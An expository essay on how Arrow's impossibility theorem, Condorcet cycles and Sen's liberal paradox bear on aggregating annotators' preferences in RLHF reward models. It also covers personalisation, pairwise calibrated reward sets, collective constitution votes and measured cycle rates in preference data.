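# Which social choice axioms bind when an AI system aggregates many users' preferences

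## Arrow's theorem and how human feedback trains a model

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine the differing preferences of a group's members into one collective decision. Its best-known result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks modest by itself. He had elections and welfare economics in mind, but researchers have more recently applied the theorem to the training of AI systems. Companies that build chatbots collect many people's judgments of the chatbots' answers and use them to shape one model that serves everybody. Because people disagree, the training has to weigh their judgments against one another. Whether Arrow's theorem limits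 how well training can do this depends on how closely the theorem's conditions fit the way such training works.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. A central technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people's judgments favour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method.

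Feedback collection begins with a prompt x, which may be a single question or the conversation so far. The model produces two responses, y and y′, and an annotator picks the better one. An annotator is anyone whose judgments of model outputs are used in training, whether a paid labeller or an ordinary user. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses instead, but they often split the ranking into pairs before using it.

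Annotators can judge only a sliver of the responses a model might give, so developers need a way to score the rest. They fit a reward model: a function r, usually a neural network, that gives each response to a prompt a single number. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

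P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance of being the annotator's choice, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88 per cent. To fit r, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the loss

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

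where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator passed over. A comparison on which r already puts the chosen response 2 points ahead adds about 0.13 to the loss. If r puts it 2 points behind, the comparison adds about 2.13.

This formula preserves little information about disagreement. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 choose y. The loss on that pair alone is smallest when the reward for y exceeds the other response's reward by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The result is the same if 70 people firmly prefer y and 30 firmly prefer the other response, or if all 100 prefer y but each chooses wrongly 30% of the time. Standard RLHF assumes the second case; Halpern and colleagues note that it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When people's values differ,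 fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences, even if nobody deliberately chose an aggregation rule. A fuller version of the formula, σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), separates a person's utility u from the choice sharpness β, which is how strongly a difference in utility affects that person's choices. The standard loss fits one r to everybody and has no β that varies from person to person.

In the last step the developers train the language model itself. Write π for the probabilities that the model gives to possible responses, and π₀ for the probabilities it gave at the start. Reinforcement learning looks for the π that maximises

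E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

on average over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and λ sets the price of drifting from the starting model. At the exact optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ). For the pair with the 70–30 split, a λ of 1 multiplies the odds of y against y′ by 7/3. A λ of 0.1 multiplies them by almost 4,800. Small gaps in reward can therefore become near-certainties in what the model writes, and so can small errors of aggregation.

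### Human comparisons in current practice

When developers first trained models this way, people were the only source of reliable feedback, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As models improved, they became another source, and their feedback and text cost far less. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early alternative, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles. Developers then give a language model a prompt, some of the principles and two responses labelled A and B, and record the probability it assigns to each label. They fit the reward model to those probabilities instead of an annotator's choices.

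Written principles have since become more central to training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude and explained that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. People still take part, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through outside platforms.

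OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists training data from users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data from the company's earlier models, and material that vendors and experienced professionals created for training. Two months earlier, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also mentioned data from users, human trainers and researchers. Its card for GPT-6 Astra adds that OpenAI made alignment improvements at points ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. Neither company's account of its training data gives the share of human comparisons, so readers can't tell how much weight they carry relative to AI feedback and written principles.

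Disagreement remains a problem after this shift. Somebody has to write the principles, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that a developer must still decide who has a say in them. Principles can also conflict over a particular response. One can then treat the principles as the "voters" and ask how to combine their rankings, which is the same mathematical problem as combining people's rankings.

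### The theorem

Take a fixed set X of options and a fixed, finite list of people numbered 1 to n. For RLHF the natural reading is a single prompt, with possible responses as the options and annotators as the people. Each person i has a ranking Rᵢ, where x Rᵢ y means that i likes x at least as well as y. The ranking covers every pair of options, allows ties, and is transitive, which means that x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z together imply x Rᵢ z. Economists call such a ranking a weak ordering. Write x Pᵢ y when i strictly prefers x to y. A list of everyone's rankings is a profile, and a social welfare function f turns each profile into a collective relation R, with strict part P. Arrow's conditions on f, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, are these:

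| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | f returns a result for every combination of individual rankings | The domain of f contains every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of weak orderings of X |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | For every profile in the domain, R is a weak ordering of X |
| Unanimity (the Pareto condition) | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking | If x Pᵢ y for all i, then x P y |
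| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case | There is no person d such that, for all x, y and every profile, x P_d y implies x P y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two | If, for all i, x Rᵢ y ⇔ x Rᵢ* y and y Rᵢ x ⇔ y Rᵢ* x, then x R y ⇔ x R* y and y R x ⇔ y R* x |

(The asterisk marks a second profile and its result.) Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions if X has more than two members.

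Suppose three annotators rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, best first. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who discovered it. Because such cycles can occur, majority voting on pairs violates the social ordering condition, though it meets the other four. Arrow proved that no other rule meets all five conditions either, and the proof applies this same pattern of rankings to any rule.

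A group is decisive if, for every pair of options, the collective ranking puts one above the other whenever all the group's members do. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. Suppose the collective ranking also puts x above y whenever all the members of some smaller group do and everyone else disagrees. Suppose the members rank x first, then y, then z, while everyone outside the group ranks y above both x and z. The collective ranking then puts x above y by assumption, and y above z by unanimity. Since the collective ranking is an ordering, it also puts x above z. But the outsiders could have ranked x and z either way, and under IIA the collective ranking of x and z can't depend on where anyone ranks y. So the collective ranking puts x above z whenever all the group's members do, whatever the others think. Repeating the argument with other options extends this result to every pair,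 so the group is decisive.

Any decisive group with two or more members can be split into two smaller groups, G and H. Suppose G ranks the options ABC, H ranks them BCA, and everyone else ranks them CAB. Everyone in G and H puts B above C, so the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking also puts A above C, then G has prevailed alone, because everyone else ranks C above A. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and H has prevailed alone, because everyone else ranks A above B. Either way, a smaller group has won one pair when everyone else opposed it, and is therefore decisive. Because the population is finite, repeated splitting ends with one decisive person, a dictator.

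Arrow's theorem also depends on two features of his framework that are not in the table. The function f takes only ordinal data, meaning which option a person prefers but not by how much, and it cannot weigh one person's gain against another's. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought comparing gains between people made no sense. The theorem does not address honest reporting, since f works on people's real preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem deals with voters who misreport theirs.

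### When a condition binds

Some of these conditions are descriptive claims that evidence could show to be false: the inputs are only rankings, no common scale exists across people, and people answer honestly. Unanimity, IIA, the absence of a dictator and the demand for a single ranking are normative conditions about what a good rule should respect. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments".

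Unrestricted domain is a demand on the aggregation rule, but its force depends on which disagreements can in fact arise. Arrow argued that if nobody knows in advance what people will prefer, the rule has to handle any combination of preferences. He accepted that a narrower requirement is enough when more is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dividing a pie among people who care only about the size of their own slice, where the rule never has to handle someone who wants a smaller one.

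Here, a condition binds when it applies and a designer can meet it only by giving up something else the designer wants. When several voters choose between two options, all five of Arrow's conditions apply but none binds, because majority voting satisfies them all. Annotators in standard RLHF also compare two responses at a time, so the conditions can conflict only when the reward model has to place three or more responses on one scale.

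### Mishra's argument

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF. It assumes that each annotator has a complete, transitive ranking of "trajectory segments", meaning stretches of exchange between a person and a model, and that a voting rule combines these rankings. The paper lists unanimity, IIA, transitivity and no dictator as axioms and leaves unrestricted domain implicit. Mishra concludes that any rule satisfying the first three gives all authority to one annotator, and so no unique voting protocol could align AI systems with everyone through democratic means. A second argument uses Sen's liberal paradox, a theorem about individual rights. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules, for example in the model card that accompanies a release, and build systems for particular groups of users instead of aiming at universal alignment.

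The step from Arrow to "no unique protocol" is looser than it looks. Arrow's theorem rules out every method that meets all five conditions. It leaves plenty of methods standing once a designer relaxes one condition, and the lack of uniqueness comes from there. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
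| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count, which ranks options by how often voters prefer them to other options, puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle by discarding its narrowest majority, puts B first.

All three methods give every voter the same weight, and equal treatment is what Mishra means by democratic norms. Arrow's theorem therefore does not show that RLHF must treat annotators unequally. All three methods violate IIA, and Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening that condition as the general lesson for aggregating rankings without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes. This supports Mishra's call for disclosure, because if three rules that look fair can pick three different winners from the same opinions, users have reason to ask which one a company applied.

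### Where RLHF differs from an election

Mishra's set-up also assumes that annotation resembles voting. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compared the two and found differences in the options, the inputs, the output and the standard of evaluation. They did not sort these differences by their effect on Arrow's theorem, though some affect it considerably more than others.

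Voters choose from a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas annotators see samples from an endless space of prompts and responses. The size of that space doesn't stop the theorem from applying, because the theorem needs at least three options and a finite number of people. Changing the prompts and annotators doesn't avoid the problem either. If no method is satisfactory for a fixed slate and electorate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, then presumably none is satisfactory for repeated use with new ones.

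The structure of the space, however, bears on unrestricted domain. Dai and Fleisig represent a text as a list of feature values and a person's reward for it as a weighted sum of those values, which rules out some opinions. For example, if one response lies exactly halfway between two others on every feature, nobody can rank it strictly first or strictly last among the three. This restriction is too weak to avoid Arrow's result. For any three responses that do not lie on a straight line in the feature space, each possible ranking follows from some set of weights, which is enough for Arrow's proof to establish a dictator over those three.

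The inputs differ as well. Voting theorists often assume a full ballot from every voter. Annotators each compare only a few pairs, with no guarantee about who judges what, and they may not represent the people who will use the system. The impossibility still holds with this partial data, although Arrow's f is defined on complete rankings from everyone. Suppose that, with a fixed assignment of pairs to annotators, some procedure turned their answers into a collective ranking that met all five conditions. Applied to complete rankings, with all other comparisons ignored, that procedure would be a social welfare function of the kind Arrow proved impossible. Partial data also raise the question of whose preferences should count, which Arrow settled by stipulation.

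Dai and Fleisig contrast an election, which outputs a winner or small set of winners, with a reward model, which can score any response, including ones no annotator has seen. This difference brings RLHF closer to the setting of Arrow's theorem, though it seems to take it further from voting theory. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, separates social choice functions, which select one winner, from social welfare functions, which rank all the alternatives, and Arrow's theorem is about the second kind. A reward model's scores are real numbers, so they rank responses without cycles, and the social ordering condition holds by construction. Another of Arrow's conditions must therefore fail. Halpern and colleagues report that, with unlimited comparisons and no constraint on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, and so it violates IIA. The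 scores contain more information than an order, but the theorem still applies because it needs only the order they induce.

Users interact only with the trained language model, which assigns probabilities to responses. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model's good aggregation properties may not carry over to the language model trained with it. Current methods produce a collective ranking, but this does not show that one is necessary.

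Voting theorists judge a rule by the axioms it satisfies or by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. Machine-learning researchers check how accurately a reward model predicts choices on new prompts, or how well a policy trained on it performs. This difference in evaluation does not change any premise of Arrow's theorem, but it does affect which normative conditions are worth stating. Dai and Fleisig argue that predictive accuracy is a sensible aim as long as annotators broadly agree, but once they seriously disagree, generalising from judgments and aggregating them become separate problems, and RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalising.

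They address this by rewriting the axioms for a scoring function. Some axioms, such as the requirement that a majority's first choice must win, have no clear counterpart. Unanimity becomes the requirement that if everyone in the population, consulted or not, would score one response above another by more than a margin ε, the reward model should do so too, even for responses absent from the training data. When ε is zero, this is Arrow's unanimity extended to unseen people and responses. When ε is larger, the condition assumes that a margin of that size means the same for each person, a kind of comparison Arrow excluded from his framework.

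## Whether one shared decision is needed

Dai and Fleisig's versions of the axioms still assume one reward model for the whole population. Arrow's theorem similarly assumes that the group must end up with one ranking, however much its members disagree. A group needs a single ranking only when its members must live with the same result. Some of a chatbot's behaviour can differ between users, so disagreement about that behaviour doesn't require a collective decision.

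### Alternatives to one answer for everybody

Personalisation goes furthest in this direction. If developers trained a separate model on each user's judgments, each model would reflect only one person's preferences. That person would be a dictator by Arrow's definition, but only over their own model, which is hardly objectionable. In practice, no user supplies enough comparisons to train a model alone. The usual workaround, which Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey, places every user's reward function in a shared space with few dimensions and estimates each person's position from a handful of choices. The system then predicts their other preferences from what other people chose. This doesn't trade one user's wishes off against another's, but it will probably serve people badly if their views don't fit the shared space.

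Developers can also aggregate preferences separately within each group. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* framework lets a community write a constitution for its own model, which is close to Mishra's advice to build systems for particular groups. But members of a community still disagree, and three of them are enough to produce a Condorcet cycle.

Another option is to show several views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest multi-winner voting rules, which pick a small, fixed number of answers that together reflect what voters want. The model can list these answers as bullet points. Everyone gets the same list, so choosing what goes on it is still a collective decision, but nobody has to settle which view is best.

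A model can also sample its answers in proportion to opinion. If 70% of people prefer one answer to a controversial question and 30% prefer another, it gives the first answer 70% of the time. A maximal lottery, a random choice that no other option or lottery beats in expected majority margin, would always give the first answer. Sampling suits questions of taste better than questions of safety, because if 5% of people wanted the model to explain how to build a bomb, it would do so for 5% of such requests.

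*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a fixed rule that spreads the shares across many decisions instead. If a type of voter makes up 30% of the electorate, the rule's rankings should agree with that type's rankings on at least 30% of pairs. Everybody still gets the same ranking, but minorities get their way some of the time.

### Pairwise calibrated reward models

Most of these alternatives need a record of how people disagree, which a single reward model provides poorly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

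Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single model with a set of reward functions r₁, …, r_k, whose weights α₁, …, α_k add up to 1. The set's support for y over y′ is the total weight of the functions that score y higher:

p̂(x, y, y′) = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, y) > rⱼ(x, y′)]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Let p* be the fraction of annotators who prefer y to y′. The set is perfectly pairwise calibrated if p̂ equals p* for every pair. Its calibration error is the average squared difference between p̂ and p*, over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the starting model.

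Three reward functions that rank the responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each with a weight of one third, exactly reproduce the earlier Condorcet cycle. Arrow's social ordering condition doesn't apply to this set of functions, because the set contains no collective ranking.

The set can be much smaller than the population. If a developer could draw k annotators at random and weight their true reward functions equally, the squared error on any pair would average p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so there is always a set of 25 functions with a mean squared error of 0.01 or less, which is a typical error of at most about 10 percentage points.

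Finding a good set of reward functions is harder, because developers never see the true ones. Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set, even for one prompt with every p* known. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. The resulting sets had lower error than the best possible single reward function, but that is a weak baseline, because a single function always predicts unanimity and so misses a 70–30 split by at least 30 points.

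Calibration on pairs also doesn't determine how many people rank each response first. If half the population ranks the responses ABC and half CBA, every pair splits evenly, as it does if half rank them ACB and half BCA. A set calibrated to one population is therefore calibrated to the other, even though nobody in the first ranks B first and half of the second does. Sampling from such a set may never produce B, even when half the population likes it best.

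A set of reward functions might also include one that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but their guarantee is weak for divided populations. Suppose the calibration error is 0.01 and even the best single function disagrees with people 30% of the time. Under the theorem, a function must then disagree with people more than 90% of the time to count as an outlier.

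### What stays collective

However a developer combines these methods, somebody has to decide what the model does before a user expresses any preference. OpenAI acknowledges in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, but it sought public input on the defaults because they are powerful. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, contains both defaults and hard rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change the defaults, for example by asking the model to insult them for fun. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb.

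The limits on personalisation are shared rules. Under the Model Spec, the model can adapt its tone to hints in the conversation, but it can depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if a user explicitly asks.

Many of these rules exist because a model's answers affect people other than the user. If someone asks for a thousand persuasive political messages, personalisation may satisfy that user, but it gives the recipients no say. OpenAI's participants judged individual responses, and OpenAI notes that such judgments may not reflect wider risks like mass manipulation, which its internal reviewers considered separately. People may also want one thing for themselves and another for everybody, so a survey in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 51 participants to choose between two constitutions twice, once for their own use and once for governing AI behaviour across the US population.

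Arrow's conditions do not bind in every collective decision. For example, a majority vote can settle whether to refuse one kind of request, because that is a yes-or-no question.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Letting people control their own affairs and decide the rest together is a natural approach that can conflict with unanimity, as Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. His condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have some pair of options that their own preference decides. No method of collective choice can satisfy both this condition and unanimity for every combination of preferences.

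Sen's example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Prude may read (a), Lewd may read (b), or nobody may read (c). In Econlib's account, Prude would most like nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd, so he ranks the options c, a, b. Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it, and ranks them a, b, c. Each has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book, which places c above a for Prude's choice and b above c for Lewd's. Both prefer a to b, so unanimity places a above b, and every option loses to another.

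Mishra concludes from the theorem that RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and therefore that no model can be aligned with everyone. Mishra's example has three outputs: party X is fascist (1), party X is not fascist (2), and a neutral answer (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. B decides between 2 and 3, which puts 2 above 3, and respect for individual preferences also puts 3 above 1. Mishra calls the result inconsistent, but it isn't, because choosing output 2 respects both rights and, since 2 is B's favourite, the annotators don't unanimously prefer another output. Sen's cycle would require B to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3.

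Sen's theorem is sound, but its liberal condition fits a shared model badly. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) points out that the condition is sensible for personal matters such as the colour of one's wallpaper. Applied to state surveillance, it would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over a policy that affects everyone. A shared model's answers about a political party go to all its users, so they are much more like surveillance policy than wallpaper.

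Personalisation makes the outputs more private, but this is not enough to avoid the paradox. Suppose the book is replaced with a chatbot's explicit fiction, which each user can switch on or off. Prude switches it off and Lewd switches it on, so only Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that only Prude did. Separate settings therefore protect both men's rights but violate unanimity. This violation seems minor, because the unanimous preference depends on each man's interest in what the other reads. If a designer counted only people's preferences about their own settings, everyone could have their favourite setting without violating unanimity.

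The same solution doesn't work once one user's outputs affect another. If Lewd has the chatbot write explicit stories about Prude and publishes them, Prude's objection concerns his own life, so a designer can't dismiss it as meddling. Whose sphere the stories belong to is then a collective decision. Rights can also conflict with each other, even without a unanimity condition. Suppose two firms use design assistants to choose red or blue packaging, and one wants to match its rival while the rival wants to look different. Whichever colours they have, one firm would use its right over its own packaging to switch.

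### Voting on written principles

Writing down shared rules and voting on them restores much of Arrow's setting. The list of principles is finite, organisers know the participants, and each person can judge many items. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, so most of them judged only a fraction of the list.

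The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group agrees with it. Then they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765 and is included. If agreement is 98% in the first group and 60% in the second, the score is 0.588 and the statement is left out, even if the first group is nine times as large, so that 94% of all participants agree.

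This formula protects a small group by giving each of its members more weight. It also violates IIA, because votes on other statements help determine who belongs to which group and can therefore change which of two principles scores higher.

Yes-or-no votes on each principle avoid Arrow's original conflict, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies consistency as a central concern when people vote on both principles and their applications. Suppose three people vote on whether a model should fulfil every lawful request, whether a particular request is lawful, and whether the model should fulfil it. The first votes yes on all three. The second thinks the request is lawful but rejects the rule and wants the model to refuse. The third accepts the rule but thinks the request is unlawful, and also wants the model to refuse. Each person's votes are consistent, yet majorities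 accept the rule, consider the request lawful and want the model to refuse it.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that use only a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues. On yes-or-no issues, with a large enough sample, majority voting agrees with the population almost as much as the best permitted combination of answers does. Qiu also proved an impossibility result like Arrow's for issues with three or more possible outcomes when every combination of collective rankings is permitted.

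After the vote, somebody still has to apply the list of principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes holding the principles fixed and comparing different ways of turning them into a verdict, such as an AI judge, a majority vote among the principles, or an order of priority. Where these methods disagree, the constitution's text doesn't determine the verdict. Item-by-item voting also presupposes a list, and Anthropic has been moving away from training Claude on a simple one, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*.

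More recent exercises have given participants less direct control. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a language model from public institutions in Switzerland, wrote an 11-article charter themselves and then asked 163 residents whether they agreed with it. OpenAI's 2025 project turned participants' disagreements with the Model Spec into proposed changes, and the company decided through internal review which to adopt. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears about AI, but did not ask them to vote on principles.

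*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the latest exercise in which a major laboratory, OpenAI, combined people's ratings of written standards. About 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for answers to particular prompts from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable score. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so one person's 10 for a new criterion has the same weight as an average rating of 5 from 16 people.

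Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and drops any that conflict. In a follow-up study, the full version ordered 75% of response pairs the same way as the crowd's averaged ranking, and the short version 76%. Both versions predicted individuals' preferences less accurately, with people preferring the higher-scoring response only a little over 60% of the time. The short version is easier to apply because it leaves out the conflicts, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

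## Collective rankings, majority cycles and random choice

Arrow required a rule for group decisions to produce a collective ranking without cycles (social ordering), whatever rankings people hold (unrestricted domain). Majority voting can't meet both conditions, but only some combinations of rankings produce cycles. A designer who wants to follow majorities can therefore check whether those combinations occur in practice, or drop the requirement for a collective ranking.

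### Why no reward model fits a cycle

In the earlier Condorcet cycle, three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, so two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model that matched all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). No three numbers satisfy these inequalities, because the first two imply r(A) > r(C), so more data or a larger network would not help.

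Training still produces scores when majority preferences form a cycle. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every response the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, when the real split is two to one. If one pair is missing from the data, the winner depends on which pair it is, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and B with C. The fitted reward for A is then log 2 higher than B's, and B's is log 2 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. Leaving out the comparison of A and B instead puts B first, and leaving out B and C puts C first.

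In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) define a reward model as capturing a group's preferences if it scores y above y′ whenever a majority prefers y to y′, even if it predicts the size of that majority badly. They proved that, barring exact ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The three inequalities above show why a cycle rules one out. If there is no cycle, some response must be a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response in a majority vote. Otherwise one could keep stepping from each response to one that beats it and, with finitely many responses, would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle. One can then build the reward model by giving the winner the highest score, setting it aside, and repeating with the rest.

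To check for majority cycles, it is enough to look for cycles of three options. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to three options.

The theorem takes agreement with every majority as its standard. A designer who accepts a different standard can always produce a ranking, for example with the Borda count. Even without a cycle, standard RLHF may not find the ranking that majorities support. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five annotators rank the responses ABC and three rank them CAB. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and C wins six, so A has the higher Borda count and RLHF favours it.

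### Cycles under random preferences

Theorists usually estimate how common cycles are by assuming random preferences. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact probability of a cycle as 1/16 for three options and a large electorate, if every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely.

Liu and colleagues studied what happens as the number of responses grows. In their random model, each response i has a positive weight λᵢ, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. Annotators draw independently of one another. If there are at least three annotators and all weights lie between fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

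1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero, though more slowly. With three annotators it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a reward model cannot accurately capture human preferences.

The random model doesn't support such a broad conclusion. In it, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log λ. A reward model therefore describes the population perfectly, and the cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of it. As the number of responses grows while their weights λ stay within fixed bounds, more of them have almost equal weights, and three annotators can't order them reliably. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018)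 similarly found that cycles are most likely when pairwise votes are nearly tied. If the panel grew while the list of responses stayed fixed, with no two weights equal, its majorities would come to match the order of the weights and the cycles would disappear.

The model also treats each annotator's opinions of different responses as independent. In the model, an annotator who likes one brief, polite answer more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to favour the next one. Real preferences have more structure, which tends to reduce cycles. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations in which 15 voters and the options are points in space, and voters prefer nearby options. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% with 50.

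### Cycles in real preference data

Measuring majority cycles requires several people to judge the same set of responses, but many preference datasets have only one annotator per comparison. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared images that four AI models had made from the same prompt. They judged nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. Majorities formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and on about 12% on average. Random rankings would give 21%. The same calculation for five people and four items gave 11% for sushi rankings, 15% for film ratings and 6% for an existing set of judgments on photo-style images. No designer's own choices contained a cycle, so the cycles came from combining different designers' judgments.

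These figures are probably a rough guide at best to cycles in a larger population. Almost half the pairs split three to two, so the majority would have reversed if one designer had changed their mind. The study also covers images rather than text, and longer lists of options would produce more cycles.

A lack of cycles makes a single ranking possible, but it doesn't show that people agree. If three designers rank the images one way and two rank them the opposite way, every majority follows the larger faction and there is no cycle. Zhu and colleagues therefore infer too much when they conclude from the low rates that the designers share a weak common ranking and do not belong to factions with incompatible tastes.

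The share of elections with a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head, varies widely across datasets. *BallotRank* (2026) found one in all but two of 538 US ranked-choice elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of all elections had one, but only 37% of city rankings did. Some of the rest had an unbeaten option that tied with another, but in 6% of all elections and 35% of city rankings, every option lost to at least one other, which implies a cycle. Judgments of chatbot responses probably resemble the small online polls more than public elections, because a few people judge many options.

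Much larger datasets come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested whether any set of scores could account for 15,001 votes among 32 models. If one could, chance alone would make about 2.5% of the variation in the log odds look cyclic. The actual figure was 4.2%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). Still, the scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and no individual cycle stood out. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that flexible models, including one that can represent cycles, improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02%.

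The odds can also have a cyclic component without there being a majority cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, the model fits imperfectly, but every majority still agrees with the ranking ABC. Both Arena studies compare whole models and pool votes over prompts and users, so they could miss cycles on particular prompts.

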